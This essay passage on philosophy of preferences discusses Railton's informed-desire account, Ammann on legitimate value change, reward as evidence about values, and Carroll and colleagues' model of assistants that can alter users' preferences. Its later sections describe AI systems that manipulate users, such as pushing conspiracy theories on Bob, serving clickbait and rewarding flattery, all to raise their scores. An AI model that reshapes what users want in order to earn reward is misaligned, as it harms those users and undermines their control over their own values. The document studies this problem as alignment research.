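The American philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. A doctor who offers him water therefore serves Lonnie's own ends, even though Lonnie asked for milk.

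This works well when a conflict depends on a mistake about facts. If Alice wants fast food because she wrongly believes that her illness has gone, her assistant should tell her that she is still ill. Huck might change his mind about slavery if he fully understood what it does to Jim's children, because he already cares about Jim. But information can change a person's aims only if it affects something they care about. Himmler knew about the killing, since he spoke to his generals about hundreds of corpses lying side by side. He also had false beliefs about race, but correcting them might not have made him care about his victims.

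It is also unclear whether anyone could be fully informed. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can't fully appreciate many different lives at once, because knowing what one is like changes how another seems. The Russian at 25 doesn't know what it is like to own the estates, and by 50 he may no longer be able to feel about the peasants' poverty as he once did. Someone who could appreciate both points of view might want something that neither the younger nor the older man would accept.

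Even if an informed preference exists, nobody can ask the informed person what it is. A doctor who speaks for the informed Lonnie has good evidence about dehydration. Someone who claimed to speak for the informed Russian would have much less evidence and could easily substitute their own politics.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, asks whether a person's values changed legitimately, whereas the answers above concern which preference is right. In her example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully for weeks until he begins to enjoy the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Ammann thinks most people will object to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's, although both changes have the same result. She suggests that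 the main difference is how much control each person had over the process, including the ability to slow or stop it.

Many cases fall in between. Ammann describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either, and the algorithm's owner profits from compulsive viewing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that never let Alice move on from her first request could therefore be at fault even if it didn't manipulate her.

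By this standard, Huck's conscience looks suspect because he learned it as a child, when he had little control over his moral education, but children learn honesty the same way. Ammann accepts that self-determination is only part of the answer, and says that parenting and education would test her account. The ability to correct course may be more useful here. Huck seems to have had some of this ability, as Clarke notes that he strongly disapproves of selling members of an enslaved family separately. His sympathy for Jim also grew during a journey he was free to leave. These facts only modestly favour his sympathy.

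The Russian seems to have lost his ideals without anyone manipulating him. If so, the change was legitimate, and his wife should probably consent. The document is harder to defend, because the younger man designed it to stop his later self from correcting course. In the reversed case, the same reasoning favours the older socialist. The standard therefore treats the two cases alike, which many people's intuitions would not. However, it does not account for the peasants' claim to the land, which his wife might reasonably put first.

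One reader objected that some good changes, perhaps including addiction treatment, require a person to give up control for a while. The reader compared this to crossing a rope bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Ammann agrees that insisting on legitimacy would rule out some good changes. For example, it would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She accepts that loss because she thinks abandoning the standard could lead to much worse outcomes.

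### Reward as evidence about values

If people can be wrong about their own values, a change of preference might be a discovery about those values. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study AI alignment, propose that rewards are evidence about a person's values and do not define them. They point to ordinary remarks like "I thought I wanted that until I tried it," in which the speaker treats their own values as something they can have false beliefs about.

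Their example is eating escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it and enjoys the taste, which is evidence that the food is good. They then learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their opinion. Next they hear that the dish is healthy. This raises their opinion without any new reward, because they already value health. Finally, they reflect that people recoil from insects automatically, decide that their disgust is weak evidence of what they value, and partly reverse the drop it caused.

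The last step is ordinary probabilistic reasoning called explaining away. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that eating a certain food goes against her values (the figures are invented). If it does, she has a 90% chance of feeling disgust. If it doesn't, the chance is 10% for an ordinary food but 80% for insects. Feeling disgust should therefore raise her estimate from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, for an ordinary food, but only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or 22%, for insects.

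Explaining away a reaction requires some idea of which reactions to distrust. Another diner might decide that the pleasant taste came from an automatic liking for rich food, and trust the disgust instead. Evidence can also mislead because it is less varied than it seems. If a hundred of Huck's neighbours praised him for returning Jim, they would not be independent witnesses, since they all learned the same morality. Avoidance can prevent someone from getting more evidence, as when Ana stopped going to the noodle bar after one bad evening.

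A more basic difficulty is that rewards help create values. A rat that works for a light after its food has become worthless has acquired a value it did not have before. If years of comfort reward the Russian for keeping his estates, they may reveal that he never cared much about equality, or they may have made him stop caring. His history of rewards could be the same in both cases.

A reader made a related objection, that learning about values implies there is a fact for a person's beliefs to converge on, and doubted that such a fact exists. Another asked where values themselves come from, as opposed to beliefs about them. Wentworth answered that people have many separate values, and that their beliefs about some may match something real while their beliefs about others don't. But he acknowledged that nobody yet understands what such a match would consist of. The proposal is therefore better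 at explaining how people reason about their values than at explaining what would make their beliefs about those values correct.

Huck comes close to this kind of reasoning when he returns to the raft and realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in. Since he would feel guilty either way, he can't use the guilt to judge which choice was right. Holton thinks, however, that the two pangs of guilt have different sources. Huck feels guilty for protecting Jim because of the rules he learned at home, but he would have felt guilty for betraying Jim because of what he had learned from their friendship. If Huck could tell these apart, he might discount the first pang, as the diner discounts disgust at insects, but he would already need some reason to distrust his town's rules.

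### An assistant that can change what people want

An AI assistant can change a user's preferences as well as choose between them. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to allow for this. The standard model has situations, actions, the probabilities of what each action will lead to, and one fixed reward function. Theirs adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same event can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it.

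In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to them and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. His total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, compared with 0 if the AI does nothing. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

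Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the AI should serve.

| Judgement the AI serves | How the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It rewards making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | It permits any influence that the user ends up approving of |
| The user's at the start | It can lock in early preferences or make the later user miserable |
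| The one the user would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the user improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence on how it changes | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| The user's at each moment, looking one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| One judgement chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the user away from it |
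| Every judgement the user could come to have, all of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Inaction is often the only thing they all accept |

Serving the user's first judgement resembles the argument for original preferences, but it can keep users in lives they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his first judgement would push him into poetry and keep him there, while he scored every step at −10. Railton's proposal is closest to choosing one judgement as correct. This works if the choice is right, but the mathematics can't determine which choice is right.

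The mathematics also does not determine whether influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, if Bob hated his first piano lesson but came to love playing, few people would object to the teacher who persuaded him to continue.

Making the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with one permanent change, an AI that serves the user's judgement at each moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed user is easier to please on average. Suppose soothing Alice's health worries lowers her satisfaction by 20 points once and then adds 1 point a week. The AI will soothe them if it plans thirty weeks ahead, but not if it plans only ten. Clickbait does the opposite, pleasing users immediately and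 disappointing them later. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid it.

Some existing training methods resemble the flawed rules. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time optimise for the user's judgement at each moment. Preference optimisation in language models rewards whatever people approve of at the end, which can include flattery. Carroll and colleagues call these matches approximate, and their examples are deliberately simple. They also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, which no real system does.

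The reward functions in Carroll and colleagues' model score events, and can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. The young Russian's wish not to become someone who would keep the land can therefore appear only indirectly, through its effects on what happens to the land. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about these changes to the model. This would let an AI take account of the wish, but it would bring back Watson's question about what authority the wish should have.

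They still think that AI systems could make acceptable compromises, because people manage to help each other without a complete theory. The last rule in the table might sometimes allow such a compromise. Without an assistant, Alice would buy the fast food. If the assistant reminds her of her earlier request and then places the order, the Alice who made that request is better off than she would have been without the assistant, and the Alice who wants the food still gets it. The rule would allow this as long as the reminder didn't spoil her meal and the convenience of using the assistant didn't lead her to order more often.
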